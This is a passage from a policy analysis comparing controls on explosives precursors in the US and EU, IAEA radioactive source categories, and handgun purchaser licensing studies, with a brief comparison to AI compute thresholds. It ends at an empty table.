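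Watchlist checks on customers are aimed at purchases like Nichols's, while fireproof buildings are aimed at storage hazards like the wooden bins at West. Different agencies handled the two problems under separate laws, and neither set of laws adequately covered West. Accidents and deliberate acts can also be hard to tell apart. ATF concluded in 2016 that someone had started the West fire deliberately, though federal accident investigators had not settled on a cause and nobody has been convicted.

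The industry responded with another voluntary scheme, ResponsibleAg, which arranges safety and security audits for dealers. As with the earlier awareness scheme, the dealers who most need an audit can decline to join.

### The end of CFATS

Congress had to renew the authority for CFATS periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. In the Senate, Senator Peters of Michigan asked his colleagues to pass the bill by unanimous consent before the deadline (Peters, 2023). Any one senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. The Senate left for its summer break, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July.

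Paul argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept new companies out of the industry and duplicated other rules. The last point had some support. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) describes a 2021 GAO comparison of CFATS with eight other federal programmes, which found that six had some requirements that overlapped with CFATS. But GAO also found gaps, because the law excluded certain facilities from CFATS.

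Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the regulated companies mostly wanted the programme back. One reason was that they could not replace its watchlist checks, because only the government can search the list. These checks began in 2015 and cost CISA about $500,000 a year. CISA vetted about 500,000 people who worked at high-risk sites or wanted access to them, and found 13 on the list.

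GAO treats the 13 as evidence of a real danger from insiders. They may have been dangerous, but the government puts people on the watchlist on suspicion, which does not show that they were planning to misuse a chemical. The count also leaves out anyone the checks deterred from applying for a job, and anyone dangerous the government had never heard of.

Nobody has made the before-and-after comparison that would help show what CFATS achieved. CISA told GAO that it had not formally assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO tried to examine the programme's old inspection records but found that CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. CISA could, however, describe the problems that its inspectors used to find and correct, such as broken intrusion alarms, poorly controlled chemicals and missing background checks.

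Supporters have tried several times to bring CFATS back. Representative Laurel Lee tried to attach it to a defence bill, according to the trade publication 3E. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would have set aside $70 million to run it. Neither effort succeeded. In January 2025 the White House approved the withdrawal of a proposed update to the CFATS regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025).

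CISA still offers free advice and training through a voluntary programme called ChemLock, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and it has cut most on-site assessments. GAO recommended in 2026 that CISA find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily. DHS rejected the recommendation, noting that it no longer had the legal framework under which CFATS had operated.

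### Options for retail sales

Before the lapse, DHS had asked the National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, to study the problem again. The resulting report, *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*, came out in November 2017 with a 2018 publication date. The committee paid particular attention to shops and online sellers because federal rules such as CFATS already covered many large industrial sites, while retail customers faced little scrutiny.

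It compared four approaches to retail sales. A ban on sales to the general public would hinder bombers most, but hobbyists and other lawful users would also lose access. Licensing would let some of those users keep buying, but it would need administrators and burden applicants. A registry of purchases would be less intrusive but would turn away fewer buyers. The fourth option was to leave the law unchanged and expand voluntary measures, such as training staff and reporting suspicious purchases. This would cost the least, but it relies on shop assistants to notice suspicious behavior and act on it.

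The committee asked DHS to analyze the costs and benefits of specific rules in more detail, without endorsing any one option itself. It also recommended more federal support for voluntary measures, and advised governments to design controls for several chemicals together, since a bomber who cannot get one may be able to use another. The 2007 law covers only ammonium nitrate, which may be another reason CISA has been slow to finish the rule.

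The committee assumed that federal rules would cover industrial sites. Those rules ended with CFATS, which has made the question of retail sales more pressing. Congress has not adopted any of the options for retail sales. The European Union had restricted what shops could sell to the public before the committee began its work.

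## How does the European Union control chemicals that can be made into explosives?

The EU's first general limits on selling explosives precursors to the public took effect in September 2014, under Regulation 98/2013. EU governments had made controls on precursors a priority in 2008, three years after suicide bombers with homemade explosives killed 52 people in London. An earlier EU chemicals law already restricted public sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate. The new regulation banned the public from buying several other chemicals above set concentrations, but any country could soften the ban by issuing licences or simply having sellers register each purchase.

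The EU replaced this law within five years of its taking effect. According to the preamble to the replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), differing national rules had obstructed trade and the controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". The new regulation, which has applied since February 2021, kept licences but dropped the registration option.

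### What the first regulation achieved

Much of the case for replacing the law came from an evaluation in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018). Commission staff found that the quantity of precursors on the market had fallen, partly because some companies had withdrawn products. In some countries that issued licences, consumers had trouble finding the restricted chemicals. Some national authorities also reported a significant drop in police cases involving precursors.

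Terrorists were still obtaining the chemicals, in some cases without stealing them. The homemade explosives they used most often required hydrogen peroxide, which the regulation already restricted.

It is hard to tell from this evidence how much the law helped. Only some governments reported a drop in police cases, and they were assessing their own systems. Deaths from terrorist bombings rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, soon after the law took effect, but a few large attacks can produce a rise like that regardless of the law. Commission staff also withheld details of individual incidents because publishing them could expose weaknesses or damage prosecutions. This was reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check which restrictions failed in which attacks.

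The staff also said that nobody could give a fully reliable figure for the cost of terrorist bombings. They cited an estimate by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, of about €779 million for 2015 and €586 million for 2016. These figures indicate roughly what prevention might be worth, but they don't measure how much the regulation prevented.

There was clearer evidence of practical problems with the law. It did not define professional use, so shops were unsure which customers could buy restricted products, and some people preparing attacks had falsely claimed to be professionals. Some online sellers did not think the rules applied to them and did not check licences or the buyer's status. In a public consultation, 77 percent of respondents were concerned about internet sales.

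### Two lists

The current regulation restricts nine chemicals and requires only reporting for another nine. The restrictions depend on concentration. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, is an ingredient of some mouthwashes and disinfectants, and anyone can buy it at up to 12 percent by weight. Between 12 and 35 percent, a member of the public needs a licence, if their country issues one. Above 35 percent, only professional users can buy it.

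The reporting list includes acetone, which has no concentration limit. The lists' names are slightly misleading, because sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals on either one. In *Preparing Bomb Attacks by Exploiting Professional User Status*, Hübelbauer (2026), a security consultant and a researcher at the University of Vienna's law school, suggests calling the reporting list "unrestricted" instead.

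Lawmakers considered three things in deciding how to treat a chemical: the threat it poses, how much of it people trade, and whether a weaker version would still work for ordinary uses but be much less useful for making explosives. If no such version exists, lawmakers must choose between taking an ordinary product away from the public and relying on sellers to notice suspicious buyers.

The public can buy ammonium nitrate only in products where its nitrogen makes up no more than 16 percent of the weight, which corresponds to 45.7 percent ammonium nitrate. This fairly strict limit is less than half the nitrogen threshold in the bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2007. EU countries may not license members of the public to exceed the EU limit, although farmers can still buy stronger fertilizer as professional users.

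The old law also allowed licences for four chlorates and perchlorates. The new law ended these licences because lawmakers concluded that the public had no legitimate use for the chemicals above the limits.

The Commission can change the concentration limits or add chemicals to the reporting list without a new law, and it has an urgent procedure for sudden threats. Adding a chemical to the restricted list requires legislation, which takes much longer. In the meantime, a national government can restrict a chemical on its own territory, but it must inform the Commission, which can order the government to lift the restriction.

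### Buying fuel for a model aircraft

Some fuels for model aircraft and cars contain nitromethane, a restricted precursor. A hobbyist can normally buy fuel containing up to 16 percent nitromethane anywhere in the EU without a licence. The seller must still report the purchase if it looks suspicious, because the reporting duty also applies below the limit.

Above 16 percent nitromethane, the rules depend on where the hobbyist lives. France does not license members of the public, so a French hobbyist is limited to fuel with 16 percent or less. In Portugal, the same person can apply for a licence, which could cover concentrations up to 100 percent. Ireland also issues licences but, according to Hübelbauer, only for nitric acid and hydrogen peroxide.

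A business that needs nitromethane for its work can buy it at any concentration in all three countries, without a licence.

Officials deciding on a licence must consider whether the applicant needs the chemical for a legitimate purpose, and whether a weaker product or a different chemical would do. They must also consider the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU, and plans for storing the chemical securely. If they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate, they must refuse. A licence lasts at most three years, and officials can revoke it. Applicants can appeal against a refusal.

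Countries can add their own conditions. Hübelbauer describes the Austrian procedure, in which applicants must be at least 18 and apply in person. They must also submit an opinion from a court-certified chemist or a suitably qualified engineer confirming that the applicant needs the chemical, that the quantity is realistic, and that neither a weaker version nor a substitute would work. Officials must also find positive reasons, beyond a clean record, to consider the applicant reliable. These requirements might deter someone who only wants a few litres of fuel for a hobby.

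Most EU countries do not offer licences. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the national systems by country, as follows.

| National system | EU countries |
|---|---|
| Prohibition for the public (16) | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
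| Licences for at least one chemical (8) | Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Law named, but system not described (3) | Austria, Germany, Spain |

Hübelbauer, who relied on an earlier version of the list, also counts eight licensing countries, but he includes Austria and Spain and leaves out Malta and Slovakia. The current version may also be out of date in places, since six of these 27 countries have sent no further information, according to the list. By either count, most EU countries have chosen prohibition.

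So for most Europeans the regulation works like a ban above the concentration limits, even though the EU allows a more graduated system. A ban is cheaper to run because nobody has to process applications, and it may inconvenience the public only slightly if weaker products work nearly as well. But it is hard on the few people with a good reason to want stronger ones.

### What sellers have to do

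When a licensed customer buys a restricted chemical, the seller must check their identity and licence, then record the amount on the licence. This makes it harder for the holder to buy more than they need by spreading it over several purchases.

A professional user shows identification, states what the chemical is for, and gives details of the business, including any tax or registration number. The seller must judge whether the stated use fits the customer's line of work. A seller who checked the customer within the past year can skip these questions if the new purchase is similar to earlier ones.

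Sellers keep the details of both kinds of sale for 18 months, and inspectors and police can ask to see them. The same rules apply to companies that sell through their own websites. These online sellers might check a licence on delivery, for example, or ask the issuing authority to confirm that it is valid.

Online marketplaces, which connect buyers with other companies, have lighter duties. They must tell their sellers about the rules and help them comply, perhaps by providing a tool for checking licences, but they do not have to check each buyer's identity or licence themselves. They must also have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and report those they find. They do not have to monitor everything on their sites, and they are not liable under the regulation for missing a suspicious sale if their procedures were reasonable.

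A seller or marketplace must notify the national contact point within 24 hours of deciding that a transaction is suspicious. The contact point has to be available day and night. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what a product is for, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. A seller who turns a suspicious customer away must still report the attempted purchase.

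The seller may refuse a suspicious sale but does not have to. A nervous employee working alone in a small shop can therefore complete the sale and call the police afterwards.

Sellers, professional users and licensed members of the public must also report a significant loss or theft within 24 hours of discovering it. They judge it significant if the missing amount is unusual in the circumstances. A fertilizer dealer would not normally have to report the small losses in transport that had worried companies commenting on the American proposal.

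These reports have sometimes been useful. In 2015 a shop in Germany told the police about a suspicious purchase, and the European Commission credits the report with helping to stop an attack on a cycle race near Frankfurt. A German court later convicted the buyer of explosives offences but did not find the terrorism charge proven, so the evidence of a planned attack was weaker than the Commission's account suggests. Still, the police might not have found his explosives without the shop's report.

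Commission staff also found that the number of reports varied greatly between countries. A low number might mean that few people were trying to buy chemicals for bombs, or that shops did not know they were supposed to report such attempts.

### Lighter checks for professionals

Hübelbauer's main criticism is that professional users face too little scrutiny under the regulation. They can buy stronger chemicals than licensed members of the public can, and usually in larger quantities, but no official has to approve them first.

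| | Licensed member of the public | Professional user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before buying | Licence from a public authority | None |
| Who assesses the need | An official | The seller |
| Criminal record | Checked across the EU | No check required |
| Storage plans | Reviewed before a licence is issued | No review required before purchase |
| Maximum strength | Set by law for each chemical | No maximum |
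| Concentrated ammonium nitrate | Not available | Available |

He also compares precursors with finished explosives. A quarry needs official authorization to buy blasting explosives, and the approval document normally specifies the companies involved, the quantity and the route. A business buying precursors only has to satisfy the seller. American permit rules leave a similar gap for ammonium nitrate.

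There are practical reasons not to require licences for professionals, though the regulation does not explain the exemption. Industry uses concentrated precursors to treat metal, coat products and make medicines, and farms use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer. The EU has about nine million farms. Even if only a minority buy restricted fertilizer, licensing them would take far more work than licensing a few hobbyists, and a farmer could lose part of a season's crop if a licence were delayed.

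Businesses are also easier to identify and trace than private customers. They usually have a registration number, a fixed address and a history of purchases that a seller can check a new order against. One purpose of the regulation is to let these chemicals move freely between EU countries, and requiring a separate licence for every business would make that harder.

These are good reasons to avoid putting every business through the Austrian procedure, but they are mostly about cost and convenience. They do not show that business owners are less dangerous than hobbyists. A registration number can confirm that a farm exists, but not what the farmer intends to do. The seller is also poorly placed to find out, since they cannot search criminal records and they lose money by refusing a good customer. AI companies face a similar difficulty when they offer more powerful tools to verified security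 professionals.

Governments could choose something between a full licence and a conversation with the seller, such as a register of approved businesses or an official check only for unusually large first orders. The unfinished American rule roughly follows the register approach, so the United States planned to vet the farmers whom the EU exempts.

### Oslo, July 2011

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist, detonated a van bomb outside government offices in Oslo, killing eight people. He then killed 69 more, many of them teenagers, in a shooting at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya.

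Breivik had registered a farming business and rented a farm, and he bought fertilizer for the bomb from an agricultural supplier. The supplier saw him as a farmer placing an ordinary order. The cooperative in Kansas had seen Nichols in much the same way, although Nichols, unlike Breivik, used a false name.

The attack came before both of the EU's precursor regulations. Norway is not an EU member, but it now follows the same rules through the European Economic Area and prohibits sales of restricted precursors to the public. Under these rules, Breivik could not have bought concentrated ammonium nitrate as a private individual. But as the owner of a registered farm, he would have counted as a professional user, because the definition includes part-time farming and farms of any size.

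An official check might not have stopped him either. He had no serious criminal record, and an official looking at his application would have seen a man with a farm who wanted fertilizer. A visit to the farm, or a closer look at whether the order suited the crops, might have raised doubts, but few governments could afford to do that for every farmer.

Months before the attack, Norwegian customs gave the security service the attacker's name as part of an international project on explosives precursors, because he had bought from a chemical seller in Poland. The security service did not investigate him in time. The purchase was small and his name was one of several dozen, so getting this right would have been harder than it looks in hindsight. But the case shows that a reporting system depends on someone having the time to follow up the reports.

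An official commission concluded in 2012 that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already approved. The most important was closing the street beside the government offices to traffic. Checks on buyers did not help in this case or at the quarries that Ravachol and McVeigh robbed, but physical barriers could have.

### An evaluation due in February 2026

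The 2019 regulation required the Commission to publish a new evaluation by 2 February 2026. That evaluation should have better data than the last one, because every EU country must now send the Commission annual figures on suspicious-transaction reports, thefts, inspections and licence applications, along with the most common reasons for refusing licences. The figures must separate online from offline activity, except for those on licences.

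These numbers will measure the system's activity rather than how many attacks it prevents. Comparing similar countries with different rules, such as a ban in one and licensing in another, might help, but attacks may be too rare to give a clear answer.

The European Commission held a public consultation between March and June 2025. In November it said the evaluation was still under way, along with an assessment of possible changes to the law. It is unclear whether the Commission met the February deadline.

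Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks the planned revision, reproduces a July 2024 announcement in which the Commission said it would address shortcomings found by the evaluation and might extend the rules to other "high-risk chemicals" that people could use in attacks. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2025), an internal security strategy, went further, promising to review the rules to include such chemicals.

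The Commission had apparently not proposed a change to the precursor rules under ProtectEU by late February 2026. It presented a directive on firearms trafficking at that time and called it the first legislative initiative under the strategy, according to Mediafax's *CE, nouă agendă de combatere a terorismului*. Any later proposal on precursors would need the approval of the European Parliament and national governments. The last revision took 14 months from proposal to adoption, and companies then had more than a year and a half before most of the new rules applied.

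## Why does a smoke detector need no licence when a hospital irradiator does?

The EU sets a separate concentration limit for each explosives precursor and has no common unit for comparing the danger of peroxide with that of fertilizer. Radiation regulators have something close to one, a numerical scale that covers different radioactive sources. A household smoke detector and a hospital blood irradiator both contain radioactive material, and the irradiator scores about four billion times higher on this scale.

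The scale starts with activity, the rate at which the atoms in a piece of material decay. Its unit, the becquerel, is one decay per second. This is so small that regulators usually use terabecquerels (TBq), or trillions of decays per second. American documents often use an older unit, the curie, which equals 37 billion becquerels.

### Exempt, general and specific

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates most civilian radioactive material but has handed much of the licensing to state governments. Its rules provide three main ways to hold the material legally.

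The easiest way to get radioactive material is to buy a product exempt from licensing, such as a smoke detector. The common type contains americium-241, whose radiation lets the air inside a small chamber conduct electricity. Smoke interrupts the current and sets off the alarm. NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors* says that most units contain one microcurie (37,000 becquerels) of americium or less. People with two detectors at home receive less than 0.002 millirem of radiation a year from them, compared with roughly 300 millirem from natural sources. Swallowing the americium would give a dose of about 600 millirem.

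Homeowners have not needed a licence since 1969, but manufacturers and distributors still do, and they have to show that the product is safe and properly labelled. The public's unlicensed access at the lowest tier therefore depends on licensing the suppliers. The rules for a detector can depend more on how it was sold than on what it contains. NRC's *Disposal Requirements for Specific and Exempt Licensed Smoke Detectors* (1981) dealt with a company that had to send back to the manufacturer the detectors it had imported under its own licence, but could throw its exempt ones out with the ordinary rubbish.

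A general licence covers somewhat riskier devices. It is written into the regulations, so a person gets one automatically by acquiring an approved device. Many buildings, for example, have exit signs that glow without electricity because they contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The owner must report a lost or broken sign and may not throw any sign in the bin. Owners of some stronger devices must also register them.

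To get a specific licence, a user must apply to the regulator, which can refuse. Hospitals, for example, irradiate donated blood so that the donor's white cells cannot attack a vulnerable patient. A hospital that wants a caesium irradiator must tell the regulator how much material it will hold, who will use the irradiator, what training they have and how the hospital will keep people safe.

The NRC is now revising many of these rules under a 2025 executive order. On 5 October 2026 it published a proposal to replace its table of exempt quantities with a table it originally drew up to decide which containers need warning labels, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026). The NRC considers the new figures a better guide to risk, and is taking comments until 4 November. Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026) describes a broader proposal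 from May that would revise or delete requirements for users across many industries.

### Dividing A by D

Activity alone is a poor guide to danger, because isotopes (different forms of an element) give off different kinds and amounts of radiation. A terabecquerel of cobalt-60 could kill someone, while the same activity of tritium is much less dangerous.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore uses a second number, D, for each isotope. D is the activity above which a source could kill or permanently injure someone if it were not kept under control. To set it, experts considered a person carrying the unshielded source in a hand for an hour or in a pocket for ten hours, a person spending days in the same room as the source, and a fire or explosion that spread the material. For each scenario, they calculated how much activity would deliver a harmful dose, such as one gray (a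 unit of absorbed radiation) to the bone marrow within two days. They used the lowest result.

The IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003) gives D as 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, 0.06 for americium-241, 0.1 for caesium-137 and 2,000 for tritium. Regulators can compare sources of different isotopes by dividing each source's activity, A, by the D for its isotope. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by this ratio.

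| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Danger from being near the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Blood irradiators, some cancer-treatment machines | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Sources for X-raying welds and pipes | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | Some fixed industrial gauges | Possibly fatal within days to weeks, but unlikely |
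| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Portable gauges, bone-density scanners | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Under 0.01, but above the exemption level | Small implants for eye tumours | No permanent injury |

For a smoke detector with one microcurie of americium:

A/D = 0.000000037 TBq ÷ 0.06 TBq ≈ 0.0000006

The IAEA lists 260 TBq as the typical activity of a caesium blood irradiator, so:

A/D = 260 TBq ÷ 0.1 TBq = 2,600

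The irradiator is well inside category 1, while it would take about 1.6 million smoke detectors to reach D. One detector slightly exceeds the international exemption level for americium, which is 10,000 becquerels, so it would fall at the very bottom of category 5. American regulators exempt it anyway because manufacturers seal the americium between layers of metal.

The boundaries depend more on judgement than the ratio does. The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of D, and the one at 10 is there because ten times D can give someone a life-threatening dose fairly quickly. The IAEA's experts chose 1,000 and 0.01 from experience, and the agency's later safety guide, *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, calls this kind of judgement "necessarily subjective".

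The IAEA also made exceptions to the ratios. It puts all generators that run on the heat of radioactive decay in category 1, even though some have ratios below 1,000, because they often stand unattended in remote places. It moved some weak industrial sources up to category 2 because the work they are used for has had so many accidents.

### Adding sources together

Several modest sources in one room can be as dangerous as a single strong one, so the IAEA tells regulators to add up the ratios:

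Total A/D = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ and so on

Suppose a company stores 0.6 TBq of caesium-137 next to 0.15 TBq of cobalt-60. These amounts are 6 and 5 times their D values, so each source alone is in category 3. Together the ratios add up to 11, which puts the storeroom in category 2. American regulators use a similar calculation, known as the "unity rule" in guidance from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). They divide each amount by the threshold for extra security instead of by D, and require the extra security once the total passes 1.

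This works only if somebody knows how much material is in one place, and nobody keeps count of exempt products. In the early 1990s David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, collected radioactive material from smoke detectors, camping-lantern mantles and old clocks, hoping to build a nuclear reactor. He never came close, but he contaminated his mother's garden shed. The authorities found out only because police stopped him about something else, and in 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency dismantled the shed and removed it as radioactive waste.

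Hahn reportedly had about 100 smoke detectors. At one microcurie each, their combined ratio is about 0.00006, still far below category 4, so the americium in them was not going to cause mass harm. But the exemption assumes that people leave the products intact, and Hahn took them apart. The NRC's rules on exempt quantities forbid combining them to produce stronger radiation, but officials have no record of purchases, so they can usually enforce this only after something has gone wrong.

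Small sources can be exempt even though people could combine them, because each one is so far below a dangerous quantity. Accumulation matters much more in category 3, where a handful of sources can add up to a category 2 quantity.

### What changes in categories 1 and 2

The NRC applies a separate set of security rules, known as Part 37, to category 1 and 2 quantities of 16 radioactive materials.

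Before letting employees be alone with the radioactive material, the licence holder must fingerprint them, get an FBI criminal-record check, review their work history and references, and decide whether they are trustworthy. It must keep the material in a secured area, detect break-ins at any hour, and plan a response with the local police. It must also report every transfer to the National Source Tracking System by the end of the next working day, and check its stock against the system's records each year.

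This is much stricter than the EU's treatment of professional users but also more practical, because far fewer organisations need a category 1 source than need fertilizer.

In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed changes to Part 37 that it said would make licensing and inspection more efficient. The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank.

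### Three undercover tests

GAO, Congress's audit office, has tested the licensing system three times with undercover investigators.

In 2007 investigators obtained a genuine licence, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security*. PBS (2007) reported that they ordered 45 industrial gauges, which together held enough radioactive material for a dirty bomb that could contaminate a city block. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The investigators cancelled the orders before delivery.

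The regulators did better in the second test, which GAO reported in 2016, as the controls worked in two of three attempts. In the third, the investigators got a licence and arranged enough category 3 purchases to add up to a category 2 quantity.

NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that the third test was meant to check whether the fixes made after the first two had worked. The fixes were not enough. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) says that investigators bought a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from each of two American companies and sent both shipments back on arrival.

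A few attempts by professional investigators cannot show how often a real criminal would succeed, and nobody is publicly known to have set off a dirty bomb. But the investigators' successful attempts all exploited the less strict rules that apply just below categories 1 and 2.

GAO asked the NRC to make sellers check every category 3 licence with the regulator that issued it, and to make licences harder to forge. The NRC agreed with the first idea but chose to use its normal rule-making process instead of issuing an immediate order. In March 2024 its commissioners failed to reach a decision on the draft rule, and two years later GAO found that the NRC had done nothing further. The NRC is also behind schedule on more secure licences, which it now expects to finish in early 2027.

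GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reported that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012, and suggested that Congress order the NRC to act. Congress had not done so by February 2025.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The NRC told GAO that a dirty bomb made from category 3 material would not have serious enough consequences to justify an immediate order, according to the trade publication HSToday. The NRC looks mainly at deaths and injuries from radiation. GAO also counts deaths that an evacuation could cause and the cost of cleaning up and abandoning buildings, which it thinks could run to billions of dollars. The National Nuclear Security Administration also considers economic damage, and pays for security at some sites that the NRC's rules leave vulnerable.

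The IAEA's scale cannot settle this argument because the agency deliberately left out economic damage. It had no agreed way to measure that damage, and cleanup costs vary from country to country. It also left long-term cancer risk out of the calculation of D. GAO has a good case that a ratio designed around acute injuries should not be the only guide to preventing dirty bombs.

### Goiânia

The worst harm from a licensed source began around the end of 1985, when a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. The clinic's licence required it to tell the regulator, but it did not. The case involved no terrorist and no false paperwork.

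In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took the part of the machine that held the caesium and broke it open. They sold the pieces to a scrapyard, whose owner noticed that the powder inside glowed blue and gave some to friends and relatives. People rubbed it on their skin. More than two weeks passed before anyone identified the cause of the illnesses that followed.

Four people died, including a six-year-old girl. Officials screened about 112,000 people and found contamination in or on 249 of them. They demolished seven houses and removed about 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

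The source held about 51 TBq, which gives an A/D of roughly 510. That ratio alone would put it in category 2, although the IAEA now treats machines of this type as category 1. The source would have been correctly rated as dangerous on this scale. But the clinic had been a legitimate buyer, and a check at the time of purchase could not ensure that it would still look after the machine years later. An annual stock check like the American one might have revealed the problem sooner, if somebody had followed up when the clinic failed to reply.

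### Does AI have a number like this?

The radiation scale works because regulators can measure activity with an instrument, and decades of medical evidence link that measurement to injury. The ratios for several sources can simply be added together. A source also cannot be copied, and it only weakens with time. Caesium-137 loses half its activity about every 30 years.

The closest equivalent in AI is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law passed in 2025 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Training compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before they release a model.

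Training compute is much less closely connected to harm than radioactivity is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous in biology than a far larger general one. Fine-tuning can also give a model dangerous abilities with relatively little extra compute. The IAEA ranks a radioactive source by dividing its activity (A) by the activity at which that radioactive material is considered dangerous (D), but there is no agreed dangerous amount of training compute. Regulators can use compute to help decide which models to examine first, but they need tests of what a model can do to judge how dangerous it is.

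## Does licensing gun buyers reduce deaths?

Bombings and thefts of radioactive material are so rare that nobody can say with much confidence how many a licence prevents. Guns, by contrast, killed 48,830 people in the United States in 2021, about 54 percent of them by suicide and 43 percent by homicide, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. With so many deaths, researchers can compare death rates before and after a law changes. Their results suggest that requiring a permit to buy a handgun saves lives, although much of the evidence comes from two American states.

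### Sorting guns and people

The strictest federal tier in the United States dates from the National Firearms Act of 1934, which covers machine guns, silencers, and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns. A buyer must register the weapon, submit fingerprints and a photograph, and wait for federal approval. The act also imposed a $200 tax, roughly the price of a new submachine gun at the time. In 1986 Congress barred private buyers from acquiring newly made machine guns, so the legal supply is fixed, and an older machine gun now usually costs more than $10,000.

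Federal rules for ordinary rifles, shotguns and handguns depend mostly on who is buying. The Gun Control Act of 1968 required dealers to hold a federal licence, largely ended mail-order sales across state lines, and barred felons and several other groups from buying guns. But dealers usually had to rely on the buyer's signed statement until the Brady Act of 1993 introduced background checks. A check normally takes minutes, and the dealer may complete the sale if the FBI has not finished within three business days. Federal law does not require private sellers to check buyers, though many states do.

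Some states also require a permit to buy a gun. Buyers must first apply to the police or another authority, often in person and with fingerprints. An ordinary background check resembles the watchlist check that DHS proposed for fertilizer buyers, while a permit is closer to Britain's dynamite certificate.

Australia is much stricter. Every owner needs a licence and a "genuine reason" for having a gun, such as farming, hunting or target shooting. Self-defence does not count. The owner must get a separate permit to acquire each gun and must register it. The conditions also depend on the weapon, so a farmer can get a simple rifle fairly easily but has to show a special need for a semi-automatic one.

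### Why ownership rates don't settle the question

American states where more households own guns have higher suicide rates. RAND (2026), a research organisation that has reviewed gun studies for a decade, found that household gun ownership is associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states. However, Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than other states with similar gun ownership.

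This does not prove that guns cause the extra deaths. As the National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) pointed out, some people planning suicide buy a gun for that purpose, and isolated people might be more likely both to own guns and to kill themselves. Studies of crime have the same problem, since people may buy guns because violence is rising. Researchers also have no direct count of gun owners, so many estimate ownership from the share of suicides that involve a gun. Using that estimate to explain suicide is partly circular.

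There are still good reasons to think access matters. Suicide attempts with guns are much more likely to be fatal than attempts by most other methods. Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Social Work Today (2015) that suicidal thoughts are often transient, so a delay during a crisis could save a life. A permit requirement could therefore help even when the police eventually approve the buyer.

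### Connecticut and Missouri

In October 1995 Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun. To estimate the effect, Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Connecticut’s Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides*, needed to know how many killings the state would have had without the law. They used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other places:

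Synthetic Connecticut's rate = w₁ × state 1's rate + w₂ × state 2's rate + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights that best reproduce Connecticut's homicide rate and other characteristics before the law, and keeps them fixed afterward. The estimated effect is the gap between real and synthetic Connecticut after the law. Researchers then repeat the calculation for states that did not change their laws. If many of those states show gaps just as large, Connecticut's gap could easily be due to chance.

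Rudolph and colleagues compared Connecticut with states chosen from the 39 that had no permit law. They estimated that Connecticut's law cut gun homicides by 40 percent over ten years, or about 296 fewer deaths according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, noted that the synthetic Connecticut used for comparison was mostly Rhode Island, with some Maryland and traces of California, Nevada and New Hampshire. Rhode Island had an odd spike in murders soon after 1995, which would make Connecticut look better. Connecticut also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun to 21 at the same time, so the estimate covers both changes.

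Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007. Webster told WRVO (2014), a public radio station, that private sellers no longer had to ask buyers any questions. His first study found a 23 percent rise in gun homicides, or roughly 60 extra deaths a year.

*Purchaser Licensing, Point-of-Sale Background Check Laws, and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, 2020) is a later study of both states, with data up to 2017. The table compares its estimates with earlier ones. The earlier suicide figures come from *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022), a review of 17 studies.

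| Law change | Deaths | Earlier estimate | Estimate with data to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
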